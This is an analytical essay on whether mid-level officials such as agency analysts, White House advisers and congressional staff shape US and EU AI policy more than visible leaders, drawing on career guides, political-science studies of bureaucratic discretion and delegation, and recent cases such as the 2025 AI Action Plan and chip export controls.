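# Do mid-level officials shape AI policy more than visible leaders?

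## What the claim says and how career guides use it

Governments make AI policy through laws, executive orders, regulations, technical standards and budgets. A politician or agency head usually announces the policy and answers for it in public, but agency analysts, White House advisers, and staff in congressional offices and committees do much of the drafting. Organisations that advise on AI policy careers often tell readers that these less visible officials have more influence than outsiders think, and sometimes more than the leaders who announce the policy.

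*Working in US AI policy* (2019) is an early and detailed statement of the case. It was published by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want careers with a large social benefit. 80,000 Hours revised the article in 2023 and has since added several guides, most of them about the US federal government. All of these publications are meant to help readers choose a job, so they combine claims about how government works with advice on where to apply.

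### Who the officials are

Mid-level officials work below the top ranks of government on the content of policy. Dean Ball held such a job in 2025, when he worked on the administration's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser. His exit interview with Statecraft, *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, is about the plan. The visible leaders above these officials are the elected politicians, cabinet members and agency heads who announce a policy and take the blame if it fails.

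Officials in the executive branch are either political appointees or career civil servants. The sitting government chooses the appointees, who normally leave when it does. A US administration has about 4,000 of them, some senior and some mid-level. One senior appointee is the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of advanced AI chips. Career civil servants get their jobs on merit and stay when the government changes. An analyst in the same bureau who works out which chips need an export licence would normally be a career civil servant. The top career managers belong to the Senior Executive Service, which has about 7,000 posts just below the senior appointees.

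The line between appointees and career staff is less firm than when 80,000 Hours first wrote about it. According to Federal News Network's *The campaign against federal workers turns ominous* (2026), a presidential order lists, agency by agency, senior management and advisory posts that will come under White House control. Partnership for Public Service's *The politicization of federal leadership* reports that the number of career members of the Senior Executive Service has fallen by 30%, while the number of presidential appointments that need no Senate confirmation has reached a record high. The Partnership also expects a new employment category, Schedule Policy/Career, to remove civil service protections from tens of thousands of employees whose work influences policy. The claim about hidden influence concerns these career staff, and an analyst who can be fired for unwelcome advice has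 more reason to keep quiet.

In Congress, personal staff work for one senator or representative and usually cover several subjects. TechCongress, a programme that places technologists in congressional offices, gives a typical example in *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025): a policy adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis who covers AI, export controls and permits for data centres. Committee staff cover only the subjects their committee oversees, and they do more of the work on legislation. A professional staff member on the Senate Commerce Committee, for instance, might negotiate the text of a bill on AI standards. Leadership staff work for the Speaker of the House and other party leaders.

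### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that staff "really" make policy could mean quite different things.

- **Staff have real influence.** The work of a mid-level official sometimes changes what a government does.
- **Staff as a group have more influence than leaders.** This is a comparison, and it needs a measure, such as the share of a bill's provisions that each side settles.
- **A staff job is the best choice for a given reader.** This depends on the reader's chances of getting the job, on the alternatives, and on what somebody else would have done in the same post.

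Any of these can be true without the others. A senator may have far more influence than any aide, and the aide's job may still be the better career choice, because very few people become senators. *Congressional staffing*, a career review by 80,000 Hours, puts the odds that a random former staffer ever wins a seat in Congress at 1 in 330. Similarly, staff as a group could decide most of the text of most bills even if a particular junior job consists of answering the phone.

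The guides most firmly support the weaker claim that staff have real influence. In the 2019 article, 80,000 Hours rejects the idea that elected officials make the decisions and federal employees just carry them out. But it says political appointees are likely to have the most influence over US AI policy, with the Senior Executive Service some way behind, and it doesn't claim that employees outweigh leaders.

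The guides compare mid-level officials with leaders mainly when discussing Congress. The staffing review opens with Pete Rouse, a Senate chief of staff so influential that people called him the 101st senator, but adds that staff work within limits that legislators set. A footnote in 80,000 Hours' November 2025 guide, *The US AI policy landscape*, goes further, repeating journalist Robert Kaiser's observation that committee staffers can have more influence on the substance of legislation than the committee's members.

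Kaiser was comparing the staff of the House Financial Services Committee with its ordinary members during the passage of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform of 2010. The committee's chair, Barney Frank, rarely deferred to those members on anything. Kaiser's account therefore supports the view that a powerful chair's staff can have more influence than ordinary committee members, but it gives no reason to think that the staff had more influence than Frank.

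80,000 Hours says in both its staffing review and its current guide to government work that the path may be a reader's best option if the reader is well suited to it. In the 2019 article, it even recommends a policy job at a leading AI company over a similarly senior one in Washington. Christians for Impact's *Should you be a Christian Congressional Staffer?* ranks congressional staffing among the most impactful roles its readers could take. But it acknowledges drawing heavily on the 80,000 Hours profile, and it opens with the same quotation and much of the same wording, so the two are not independent evidence for the claim.

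### What the interviews can support

For the 2019 article, 80,000 Hours asked federal employees whether individuals can influence the government, and most of the mid-level and senior people it spoke to could give an example from their own work. The examples included starting programmes worth tens of millions of dollars, saving hundreds of millions, and moving billions to uses that might do more good. The organisation also divided the federal budget by the number of officials at each level, as a very rough check on how much money one person might oversee.

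80,000 Hours acknowledges that it has "not been able to vet these stories", and concludes only that such employees at least feel they can sometimes have a large positive influence. People asked for an example also tend to describe the best episode of their career, which is weak evidence about an ordinary year. And the interviews included both mid-level and senior employees, so some of the larger sums may belong to people near the top.

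The employees also said they were seldom responsible for remarkably good things. They thought they had more often stopped a policy that would have done unintended harm. This is plausible, since blocking a proposal that needs many sign-offs usually takes less power than getting it through. But it is very hard to check, because a harmful rule that was never issued leaves little public trace, and an official who argued against it can't easily know whether it would have failed anyway.

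The 2019 article also argues, without relying on anyone's recollections, that elected officials depend on specialists in government because they have to deal with every subject. They need specialists to help set priorities and goals as well as to carry things out. Limited time makes them more dependent. In a 2012 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, House members said they spent about 35% of their time in Washington and only about 12% of their time in their districts on legislative and policy work.

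The argument shows that leaders need expert help, but not that experts control them. A senator can listen to an aide, an agency, a think tank or a lobbyist, and can replace an aide whose advice is unwelcome. Many aides aren't specialists either. 80,000 Hours heard of people with science backgrounds who ended up responsible for important issues outside their field because colleagues assumed they knew the most about anything technical. *Many AI policy careers won't matter*, an 80,000 Hours newsletter from February 2026, advises that technical expertise counts for more in think tanks and federal agencies than in most congressional jobs. Congressional aides are often useful because the member trusts them and they have time to read the bill.

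### Kennedy's 95% and the $100 million budgets

The staffing review is based on conversations with only four people (one current staffer, one former intern and two senior federal employees), plus several books and articles. 80,000 Hours says that there isn't much evidence on the role staffers play in legislation and that more evidence could change its conclusions.

Its most quotable item is an estimate by Ted Kennedy, who sat in the Senate for almost 47 years. He wrote in his 2009 memoir that staff now do 95% of the "nitty-gritty" work of drafting bills and negotiating their final form. Kennedy was a senator giving credit to staff, so the usual worry about staff inflating their own importance doesn't apply. He had also watched staff take on this work, which he called an enormous shift of responsibility over forty or fifty years.

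The figure is still an impression, because Kennedy didn't count anything. He was estimating a share of the work, which doesn't show how much aides decide. A senator who spends one hour telling an aide which provision to protect and which to trade away may have made the main decisions in a bill that takes the aide three months. How much is left for the aide to decide depends on how detailed the instructions were.

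The review's named cases are more useful because they show what a staffer did. Julie Chon spent six years in finance before she joined the staff of the Senate Banking Committee. Its chair, Chris Dodd, was sponsoring the Senate's financial reform bill. Chon sought out experts on derivatives, the contracts that had spread losses during the 2008 crash, and brought two of them to brief senators and staff. The draft bill that followed had a strong section on derivatives. Chon told Kaiser, "We developed Senator Dodd's positions."

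Tim Westmoreland worked for Henry Waxman, who chaired a House subcommittee on health. While Westmoreland was visiting the Centers for Disease Control, a scientist told him about a deadly pneumonia among gay men in Los Angeles. In April 1982 he organized the first congressional hearing on what became known as AIDS. Waxman credited staff with bringing the disease to his attention.

Both staffers clearly had influence, but it is less clear how much would have been different without them. According to Kaiser, Chon discovered at a meeting in Turkey that an international consensus for stricter regulation of derivatives was already forming. Waxman's district included West Hollywood, where some of the first cases appeared, so he would probably have heard about the disease before long. Westmoreland may have gained him some months, which matter a good deal in an epidemic.

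The review also cites a 2015 doctoral dissertation by Sara Hagedorn, who found that even the most junior personal staff develop ideas and present them to the member. 80,000 Hours notes in a footnote that Hagedorn counted any influence on any policy, however minor, and interviewed only staffers, who "might overestimate their influence". She also studied personal staff, while the review recommends working for a committee.

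Government employees also told 80,000 Hours of several occasions when one staffer on an appropriations committee, which writes the bills that fund agencies, raised or cut an agency's budget by about $100 million or more. A senior official said that adding $100 million to excellent government programmes is worth about as much as moving $50 million to similar programmes outside government. From this, 80,000 Hours concludes that a well-placed committee staffer might do as much good as someone who moves tens of millions of dollars to the best programmes in a field. It estimates that a programme officer at a foundation influences at most $10–20 million a year.

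The review gives no agency, year or name for any of these occasions, so nobody can check them against the budget record. It also leaves unclear what the staffer did in each case. An appropriations bill needs the agreement of the committee's chair and the votes of its members, so "raised the budget" could mean that the staffer persuaded a reluctant chair or filled in a number that nobody senior cared to dispute.

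The second reading would make the stories fairly easy to believe. Congress allocated about $1.7 trillion in discretionary spending in 2022, and $100 million is roughly one part in 17,000 of that. Leaders don't have time to fight over sums of that size, but they can be decisive for an AI programme. According to the policy landscape guide, the government spent about $69 million on its national AI research institutes in 2024. If the stories are accurate, they show that staff have a lot of influence over items that leaders leave alone, but not that staff can win an argument with a leader who wants something else.

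### The advice in 2026

80,000 Hours' current guide, *AI policy in the US government*, still makes the optimistic claim, in brief. It says decision makers often defer to experts such as agency employees and congressional staff, so "even people in relatively junior roles can make a big difference". It adds that implementation, meaning getting details right and drafting language that holds up, is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas.

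80,000 Hours' job advice is less favourable to junior roles. It rates political appointees as more impactful than civil servants, arguing that appointees shape strategy and direction while civil servants carry out existing rules. It generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job because promotion to a senior post takes so long. It makes an exception for people who are already fairly senior or bring a lot of relevant experience from outside.

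If implementation is the bottleneck, the people who implement policy ought to rank higher than they do. Their ranking could make sense if the important choices in implementation are made well above the entry level, some of them by appointees, as the guide's remark about slow promotion suggests. But then "relatively junior" has to mean something like an experienced committee aide, and new graduates who take it to describe a first job will be disappointed. The 2019 article more bluntly told readers to expect the median person working on AI policy to have little social impact, and it recommended the path for the sake of the few who happen to be in the right place at the right time.

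Since late 2025 the advice has focused on finding that place. The policy landscape guide lists five kinds of institution: the White House, where about 2,000 staff help oversee an executive branch of around three million people; federal departments; Congress; state governments; and think tanks and advocacy groups. 80,000 Hours thinks federal work usually offers greater potential influence, but notes that state governments have small staffs with little technical knowledge, so one capable hire can have an outsized influence. The February newsletter makes the same point in its title, which says that many AI policy careers won't matter.

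80,000 Hours offers three rules of thumb for jobs in Congress. A job in the Senate tends to carry more influence than one in the House, a committee job more than one on a member's own staff, and a job with the majority party more than one with the minority. Committee jobs rank higher because committees revise bills and decide whether to move them forward. The guide adds in a footnote that one influential member can matter more than an entire committee, and that working for such a member can be the better choice.

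According to this advice, a staffer's influence depends heavily on the boss's. The older staffing review tells readers to ask how powerful a member is before joining their office, and warns that the staffer will be out of a job if the member loses the next election.

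## How drafting and implementation give officials discretion

A powerful boss helps a staffer shape policy only if the staffer has something left to decide. Discretion is political scientists' term for the range of choices an official can make without breaking an instruction or a law. They have studied it at several levels of government, and the best-known work is about people in jobs well below those the career guides recommend.

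### Front-line workers

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) describes teachers, police officers, social workers, judges and other public employees who deal with citizens face to face and have a lot of discretion over how to treat each one. They have too many cases for the time available, so they develop routines and shortcuts. Lipsky argues that these routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". For a family applying for public housing, for example, the policy is in effect how the clerk handles the application.

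Detailed rules don't necessarily remove this discretion. In December 1968, under federal pressure to integrate its projects, the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule meant to take discretion away from its staff. Applicants would get offers only from the three projects with the highest vacancy ratios, and anyone who refused them would go to the bottom of the waiting list. Many employees disliked the rule. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, while other applicants' files went missing. Some project managers didn't report their vacancies, and the integration plan failed.

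An analyst who drafts a definition in an AI regulation may settle it for everyone the regulation covers. A front-line worker, by contrast, decides individual cases, and those decisions amount to policy only because thousands of colleagues make similar ones. (Chicago alone had 26,680 schoolteachers when Lipsky was writing.) Lipsky says that policy elites and administrators above the front line set the major dimensions of policy, such as benefit levels and categories of eligibility. Mid-level officials help to write these, so his book is weak support for the career advice.

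One of his mechanisms does carry over to office jobs. Federal civil rights compliance officers had so many duties and so few resources that they could set their own priorities. Any agency office with more mandates than its staff can carry out is in a similar position.

### What middle-ranking officials work out

The closest study of the right tier is British. Page and Jenkins (2005), in *Policy bureaucracy*, interviewed 140 middle-ranking civil servants about their daily work. Edward Page then drew on those interviews and on related studies of bills and regulations in a lecture, *How Policy is Really Made* (2006). He divides policy into four components, and illustrates them with the UK's Adoption and Children Act 2002:

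- Principles are general views about how to run public affairs, such as privatisation or consumer choice.
- Policy lines are strategies for particular problems. One line in the Act aimed to increase the number of potential adoptive parents, and another dealt with lax adoption laws in other countries.
- Measures are the instruments that put a line into effect, such as the legal requirements for people who enter the country with children who aren't their own.
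- Practices are what officials do when they apply the measures, for example how staff at a port treat a family returning to the UK.

Lipsky studied practices, whereas the officials Page met worked mostly on policy lines and measures, though they had some part in all four components. Page thinks this work shapes much of a policy's scope and impact, because ministers rarely have the details in mind when they commit to a law. A law on dangerous dogs can be powerful or almost useless depending on how the drafters define a dangerous dog. A law that lets the state seize drug dealers' assets can also be almost useless if the drafters leave a loophole for the family home.

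These officials often received very broad instructions. One team had to redesign the formula that distributes billions of pounds of central government money to local authorities. Apart from a request to stop rewarding fire services for having more fires, ministers seem to have asked only for a system that was "fairer" and "more easily understandable". Page points out that these aims almost contradict each other. A formula that takes account of more local differences may be fairer, but it is also harder to follow, and the team had to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Another official, responsible for a white paper on a major public service, had to find out what should be in it by talking to people.

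Officials who wanted more guidance asked the minister for a "steer". Page describes this, with slight exaggeration, as an instruction that the minister won't necessarily hold them to and that they can try to change without losing face. Before asking for one, officials had to take the work far enough to reach a clear decision point. They might then offer the minister a set of alternatives, and most of them mentioned that some of these could be straw men. The minister then has the final say, but officials have framed the choice. Ministers had to approve anything significant, which discouraged officials from acting alone, yet many officials complained that they couldn't get the minister to engage with an issue at all.

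British officials didn't feel that they had much discretion, and they didn't regret it, according to 't Hart's (2006) review of Page and Jenkins's *Policy Bureaucracy*. They looked for cues in speeches and in their dealings with superiors, tried to guess what the minister would accept, and sought approval at each important stage, because a proposal without support from the top wouldn't survive. Page and Jenkins call this "invited authority".

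The two descriptions are compatible. An official can make many decisions but add few personal preferences to them by trying to decide as the minister would. This only works if the minister has a view to guess, and ministers may not have had one on the dull and detailed matters they ignored.

't Hart doubts the study's favourable account of these officials. The interviews lasted 20 minutes, and the researchers didn't speak to the officials' superiors, who might have told a different story. An official who had steered a weak minister towards a favourite scheme had good reason not to mention it. The study is good evidence of what these officials worked on and how vague their instructions were, but much weaker evidence that they always used their freedom loyally.

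### How much the officials knew

Most of the officials in the British study weren't specialists, although staff influence is usually explained by leaders' dependence on specialists, as it is in 80,000 Hours' 2019 article. When interviewed, the officials had been in their posts for an average of 17 months, and a full stay lasted about three years. Of the 104 who described their earlier work, 69% had done nothing similar before. One official with no experience of regulations or policy work had to write regulations for a fairly high-profile agency, and got help from a colleague's uncle, a member of Parliament.

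These officials had time to work on the problem and knew how to get a proposal through government. Page and Jenkins call this "improvised expertise"; 't Hart prefers "process expertise". A technologist who joins a ministry might therefore be rare and valuable but get fewer ideas adopted than generalists with a better sense of how the minister thinks.

Page found one or two exceptions. Some of the officials behind the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 had worked in the field for a long time. He credits them with starting the process and with ideas that the Labour Party later put in its 2001 manifesto. These specialists helped to get a problem onto the agenda, which generalists on a three-year posting would find hard to do.

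Sweden makes the link between expertise and freedom look even weaker. Officials there often spend much of their careers on one subject, yet Page found that they had less freedom than British officials. The state secretary, a political appointee as senior as the top civil servant in a British ministry, saw even fairly junior officials every week. Political advisers were active in developing policy. The officials told Page that the political direction was clear at every stage, and they followed it.

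Page had only just begun comparing countries, starting with Sweden, but the contrast suggests that officials' discretion depends a good deal on how often they meet someone who can speak for the leader. Sweden's small ministries make such meetings easier. In the US, political appointees hold some middle-level jobs, so an American analyst may get clearer direction than a British one with equally broad written instructions.

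### When politicians get involved

In *Policy without politicians*, Page (2012) tested whether officials run policy on their own by tracing 52 decrees from 2005 to 2008 in France, the UK, Germany, Sweden, the United States and the European Union, and interviewing more than 90 officials. Decrees are laws that the executive makes without full scrutiny by the legislature, such as American regulations. They attract little publicity, so if officials do run policy without politicians, it should be easiest to see there.

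Politicians or their advisers were actively involved in 40% of the decrees, or about 21 of the 52. Hogwood (2013) reports in a London School of Economics book review that this was more than Page had expected, although the involvement wasn't always sustained or strategic. Officials generally warned politicians about controversial issues so that the politicians could step in.

Officials had little discretion in some of the other 60%. In what Page calls consequential policy-making, officials work without politicians, but earlier decisions or those of other authorities leave them few choices. An official writing a regulation required by a treaty may never hear from a minister yet have almost no discretion. Even where officials did have choices, they often used them to keep a measure legally sound and consistent with existing policy, or to suggest improvements to the measure.

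A sample of 52 decrees is too small to predict how often politicians will step in elsewhere, as Page acknowledges. It also leaves out major legislation, in which politicians presumably take more interest.

### Who sets the agenda and who shapes the alternatives

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) distinguishes the influence of leaders from that of staff. Kingdon conducted 247 interviews between 1976 and 1979 with people in and around the US federal government who dealt with health and transport. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, he concluded that visible participants, such as the president and prominent members of Congress, affect the agenda, which is the list of problems that government takes seriously. A hidden cluster of specialists, including academics, career bureaucrats and congressional staffers, affects the alternatives, which are the options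 government considers for solving those problems.

Page overstates Kingdon's view when he reads him as saying that the role of bureaucrats is "subordinate and effectively limited to implementation". Kingdon found that career civil servants had far less influence than political leaders over the agenda, but he put them in the group that shapes the alternatives before a decision. Page's own findings fit this scheme better than he acknowledges. The team that redesigned the local government grant was working out alternatives for a problem that ministers had chosen.

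Whoever shapes the alternatives can have a great deal of power. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider called defining them "the supreme instrument of power" (quoted in Carpenter 2025, *Heuristic Agenda Closure in Administrative Government*). President Clinton's health care reform shows how much a leader needs those alternatives. The reform was prominent on the agenda in 1993, but the specialists hadn't settled on a proposal, and it had trouble moving towards a decision.

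The division isn't strict, however, because members of Congress can affect both agendas and alternatives. Senator Bill Bradley, for example, spent years developing proposals that contributed to the Tax Reform Act of 1986. Kingdon also gave up tracing ideas to their origins, because each source turned out to have an earlier one. That is a problem for accounts like that of Julie Chon's work on derivatives, since a staffer may bring a leader an idea that was already circulating.

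The hidden participants also have the least control when a decision is made. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, describes a later extension of Kingdon's framework in which many people help set the agenda, only those with formal authority decide, and participation widens again during implementation. A leader can quickly reject an option that an official has spent years developing.

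### Why leaders delegate

Some of the vague instructions in Page's study may have been careless, but a leader can also have a good reason to leave a choice to a subordinate. Political scientists have built formal models of when that makes sense. *Delegation* (2013), a chapter in the textbook *Formal Models of Domestic Politics*, sets out the basic trade-off for a legislature. The official knows more than the legislature and can fit the policy to the circumstances, but may want something different.

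Suppose a leader wants an outcome of 0 on some scale. The outcome is the government's action plus a shock, such as how companies respond to a new rule. The shock is equally likely to fall anywhere between −3 and 3, and only the official sees it before acting. The leader's loss is the square of the outcome's distance from 0, so an outcome of 2 gives a loss of 4.

If the leader fixes the action at 0, the outcome equals the shock, and the average loss is 3 (the variance of a uniform distribution 6 units wide, 6²/12). If the leader delegates to an official who prefers an outcome of *d*, the official sees the shock *s* and takes the action *d* − *s*. The outcome is then *d*, and the leader's loss is *d*². Delegating is better for the leader than fixing the action if *d*² is less than 3, that is, if *d* is below about 1.73.

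Greater uncertainty raises this limit. If the shock ranges from −6 to 6, fixing the action in advance gives an expected loss of 12, and the leader would delegate to an official up to 3.46 away. If the shock ranges only from −1 to 1, the limit is 0.58. Leaders should therefore leave more to officials on technical subjects where the right action is hard to know in advance, including much of AI policy.

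A leader can also delegate part of the choice, for instance by putting a ceiling on the official's action. In this example the best ceiling is 3 − *d*, the average of the actions the leader would want in the cases where the ceiling constrains the official.

| Official's preferred outcome (*d*) | Leader's loss with full delegation | Best ceiling on the action | Leader's loss with the ceiling | Average outcome with the ceiling |
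|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.22 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The official who agrees completely with the leader gets the most freedom but doesn't move the average outcome away from 0. The official who wants 3 faces such a tight ceiling that the action is always 0, as if the leader had fixed it. An official who disagrees moderately moves the average most, but only half as far as he or she wants. Wide discretion can therefore reflect agreement between the official and the leader, and doesn't necessarily mean that the official has independent influence.

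The loyal official still matters, because without that person's knowledge the leader's average loss would be 3 instead of 0. An AI specialist who shares a senator's aims could make a large difference by getting the details right, without changing those aims.

In *Delegating Powers* (1999), Epstein and O'Halloran applied this kind of reasoning to Congress, which can write a detailed law itself or leave the details to an agency. Their theory predicts that Congress will delegate more when it and the executive want similar things, and when the effects of a policy are more uncertain. In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan treated longer and more detailed statutes as a sign that legislators were leaving officials less room. They expected such statutes when legislators disagreed with the executive and had the capacity to write them.

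Neither prediction holds under all assumptions. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, complained that few researchers had looked beyond the standard assumptions. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, changed one of them by allowing only a limited number of possible shocks. They found that, under this assumption, a leader may give no more freedom to an official whose preferences are slightly closer to the leader's own, and more uncertainty doesn't always lead to more delegation.

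The example assumes that the official sees the shock. An official who knows no more than the leader would produce an average loss of *d*² + 3, which is never better than fixing the action. Yet British ministers left large choices to people who were new to the subject, probably because ministers have little time and even fixing the action takes some work. An official with a few months to study a problem may soon know more than a minister with an hour, but a leader who delegates to save time may not have checked whether the official agrees. Officials probably have more independent influence in such cases than the example suggests.

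Delegation also affects which options anyone considers. In an essay he calls preliminary and speculative, Carpenter argues that US agencies now make as much policy as Congress does. He suspects that agencies choose from a narrower range of solutions because they specialise and hear mostly from the industries they regulate. In *Bureaucracies and policy ideas*, Bach concludes from earlier research that policymaking in the executive is best understood at the level of organisations, not individuals. An analyst with wide formal discretion may still choose among options that the agency settled on years before.

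Agency officials and congressional staff can also take discretion from each other. *Agenda Influence Under Information Asymmetry* (2026), a preprint on Congress, argues that an agency's influence over the legislative agenda depends on the gap between its capacity and that of the committee it deals with. If Huber and Shipan are also right, a committee that hires people who understand AI can write more detail into the law and leave less to the agency. The career guides recommend both kinds of job, but a committee aide who gains influence this way may take some of it from an agency analyst.

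## How leaders and staff divided recent AI policy decisions

### The AI Action Plan

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 is an unusually well-documented case of a mid-level official writing AI policy, because the official, Dean Ball, has described the work in detail. President Trump set the aim in his first days back in office, when he ordered a strategy for American "dominance" in AI. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the writing. Ball told Statecraft that OSTP had "no formal power". It had no budget to hand out and controlled none of the important points where a policy can be blocked.

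Ball spent much of his first two weeks in the job on a first draft of the plan. In an essay on Hyperdimensional, his newsletter, he says the draft wasn't very different from the final document. The plan makes more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies, on subjects that include science, defence and permits for data centres. Trump had asked for dominance, and it was mostly Ball who worked out what that meant for details such as environmental permits.

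Ball also "held the pen" while agencies commented on the draft, which meant he chose the wording when two agencies disagreed. He designed the clearance process, in which agencies consent to a text. Each agency received only the objectives that concerned it, so he ran somewhere between 20 and 40 small negotiations at once. Agencies saw the whole plan at the last minute and cleared only their own parts, so they had little chance to object to the overall strategy.

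Ball could do this because the plan recommended actions to agencies rather than requiring them, which also meant that an agency could ignore it. He spent about two and a half months persuading agency leaders to support a text that was already three-quarters finished. If an agency stalls on a recommendation and staff can't resolve the problem, his remedy is a call to the White House chief of staff.

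Some subjects were also outside Ball's control. The Bureau of Industry and Security writes its own rules on chip exports, so the plan calls for strict enforcement of whatever controls exist without addressing their content. Ball favoured a worldwide licensing rule for AI chips, but felt free to say so publicly only after he had left.

Almost everything known about this division of labour comes from Ball, who might overrate his own part, though he says that he was "not the sole author". The case is good evidence that a mid-level official can choose most of the contents of a national strategy, but weaker evidence that such an official acts independently. Ball recalls that the White House personnel office asked candidates what position the president would take on questions he had probably never considered, such as legal liability for AI, and had them argue for their answer. The British officials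 in Page's study learned on the job to guess their minister's views, whereas the White House tested candidates for this skill before hiring them.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also began with a broad political promise. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, said she would put forward AI legislation in her first 100 days. A team led by an official named Gabriele Mazzini drafted the proposal, which the Commission published in April 2021. It mainly regulated AI by how it was used, so software for screening job applicants, for example, counted as high-risk. It contained no specific rules for general-purpose models like those that later powered ChatGPT.

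The European Parliament and the member governments added those rules during the negotiations. Parliamentary advisers did much of the detailed work, such as Laura Caroli, who worked for Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, and Kai Zenner, who worked for a German member, Axel Voss. But when the rules became controversial, politicians took over. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding obligations for the most capable models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The negotiators reached a compromise that December.

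Under the final law, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and its developer then has extra duties. A threshold ten times higher would have spared most developers at the time. Ministers could judge whether they wanted binding rules, but few could have judged where to set the threshold without expert advice.

### Chip exports

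Staff and leaders have taken turns shaping American controls on AI chips. Ball told Statecraft that, based on public accounts and what he had heard privately, White House staffers "very heavily influenced" the Biden administration's controls. One of them was Ben Buchanan, an adviser from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) repeats a description of him as "one of the key architects" of the restrictions. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither shows which provisions would have been different without him.

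In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a much broader regulation, usually called the diffusion rule. It sorted countries into groups and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. Ball thought a simpler worldwide rule would have been good for American industry, but that this one had offended people with its "strange classifications" of countries. The restrictions on China that Biden introduced in 2022 outlasted the diffusion rule, although the Washington Examiner's statement that Trump rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports" could suggest that he dropped all the controls.

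Trump then loosened the restrictions on China himself. In April 2025 the administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall within the existing limits, and in July it allowed them again. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a 25% share. Mid-level officials could not have made these decisions and had no obvious way to stop them.

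The decisions still left work for drafters. Between the H20 and H200 announcements, Ball argued that "some chips to China" wasn't yet a policy, because someone would have to decide how much better than China's best chip an exported chip could be and how many Nvidia could sell. Export officials have to turn such questions into technical limits and licence conditions, and a limit set too high or too low can defeat the purpose of a president's announcement.

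### When cabinet members step in

Ball describes White House staff as watching for the moment when their work gets the president's attention. AI got that attention more often in 2026. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter imposing export controls on the AI developer Anthropic, and the company's Fable and Mythos models were taken down. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, the controls in effect created a licensing regime that could extend to other developers.

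Axios doesn't identify who wrote the letter, so a staffer may well have settled its terms. But cabinet members handled the politics. Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing. While Lutnick discussed access to advanced models with foreign leaders at the G7 summit, Chris Fall of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held technical meetings in Washington.

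When Axios wrote, the White House was losing the two advisers who had designed much of its AI agenda. David Sacks had moved to an outside advisory council, and Sriram Krishnan was about to leave. Of the four people Axios profiled as gaining influence, Lutnick, Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles were already among the most senior people in government. The fourth, Ryan Baasch, was a National Economic Council aide who had worked with Sacks and Krishnan on overriding state AI laws. Much of this rests on unnamed sources, who may have been promoting their allies, and Axios said the line-up was only "for now". But it suggests that when an adviser leaves, their influence may pass to a cabinet member instead of the next person in the job.

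### How leaders control staff

Approving drafts is the most routine form of control, but it works only if the person approving has time to read them. Agencies gave Ball two hours to clear recommendations in memos that left out the context he needed to judge them. He cites this as proof that the "deep state" is real. He also withheld context from agencies when he decided to show them only parts of the Action Plan.

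Leaders can insist on reviewing more decisions themselves, but this slows work down. Statecraft's interviewer cited reports from May 2025 that Lutnick was personally approving every Commerce Department contract worth more than $100,000. At the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which is part of the department, more than 200 contracts were waiting for his approval, some for office supplies.

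Leaders can avoid some of that work by choosing staff who already agree with them. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, compared the members of the Chief AI Officers Council, which coordinates the government's own use of AI, under Biden and Trump. They found a shift from a broad mix of backgrounds towards cybersecurity, data and operations, in line with Trump's emphasis on using AI faster. They also report that 89% of Trump's members had their previous job in government, against 19% of Biden's. That comparison is shaky because they classified Biden's members by the job they held before joining the council and Trump's by their current job, and because Trump's council had only nine members.

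The administration tried to select career staff in a similar way, asking applicants to name one of Trump's executive orders and explain how they would help advance it. AFGE, a federal employees' union that sued over the question, reports that a judge blocked it in September 2026 because it probably violated the First Amendment. The government then replaced the question.

A reorganisation can also shift influence without any hiring or firing. When Marco Rubio restructured the National Security Council in May 2025, "anything vaguely AI-related" passed by default to Ball at OSTP. This made OSTP more important inside the White House, but Ball thought it might also have weakened the office in dealings with departments, because it no longer had the council's support against a reluctant cabinet secretary.

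### Schedule Policy/Career

Until 2026, leaders could rarely fire career civil servants. The government needed a reason, such as misconduct or poor performance, to dismiss almost any of them, and they could usually appeal.

Trump created a category of federal jobs called Schedule F in October 2020. Biden revoked it in 2021, and in 2024 his administration adopted a rule to protect the appeal rights of employees whose jobs were reclassified. Trump revived the category on the first day of his second term and renamed it Schedule Policy/Career. The government received about 40,500 comments on the proposed rule to implement the new category, and 94% opposed it.

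The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, published the final version, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), on February 6. OPM argues that federal law is now so large and complex that presidents must delegate to "thousands of career civil servants involved in policy formulation". It adds that presidents and agency heads find it extraordinarily difficult to check whether these people are following the president's priorities. OPM estimated that about 50,000 positions influenced policy enough to qualify.

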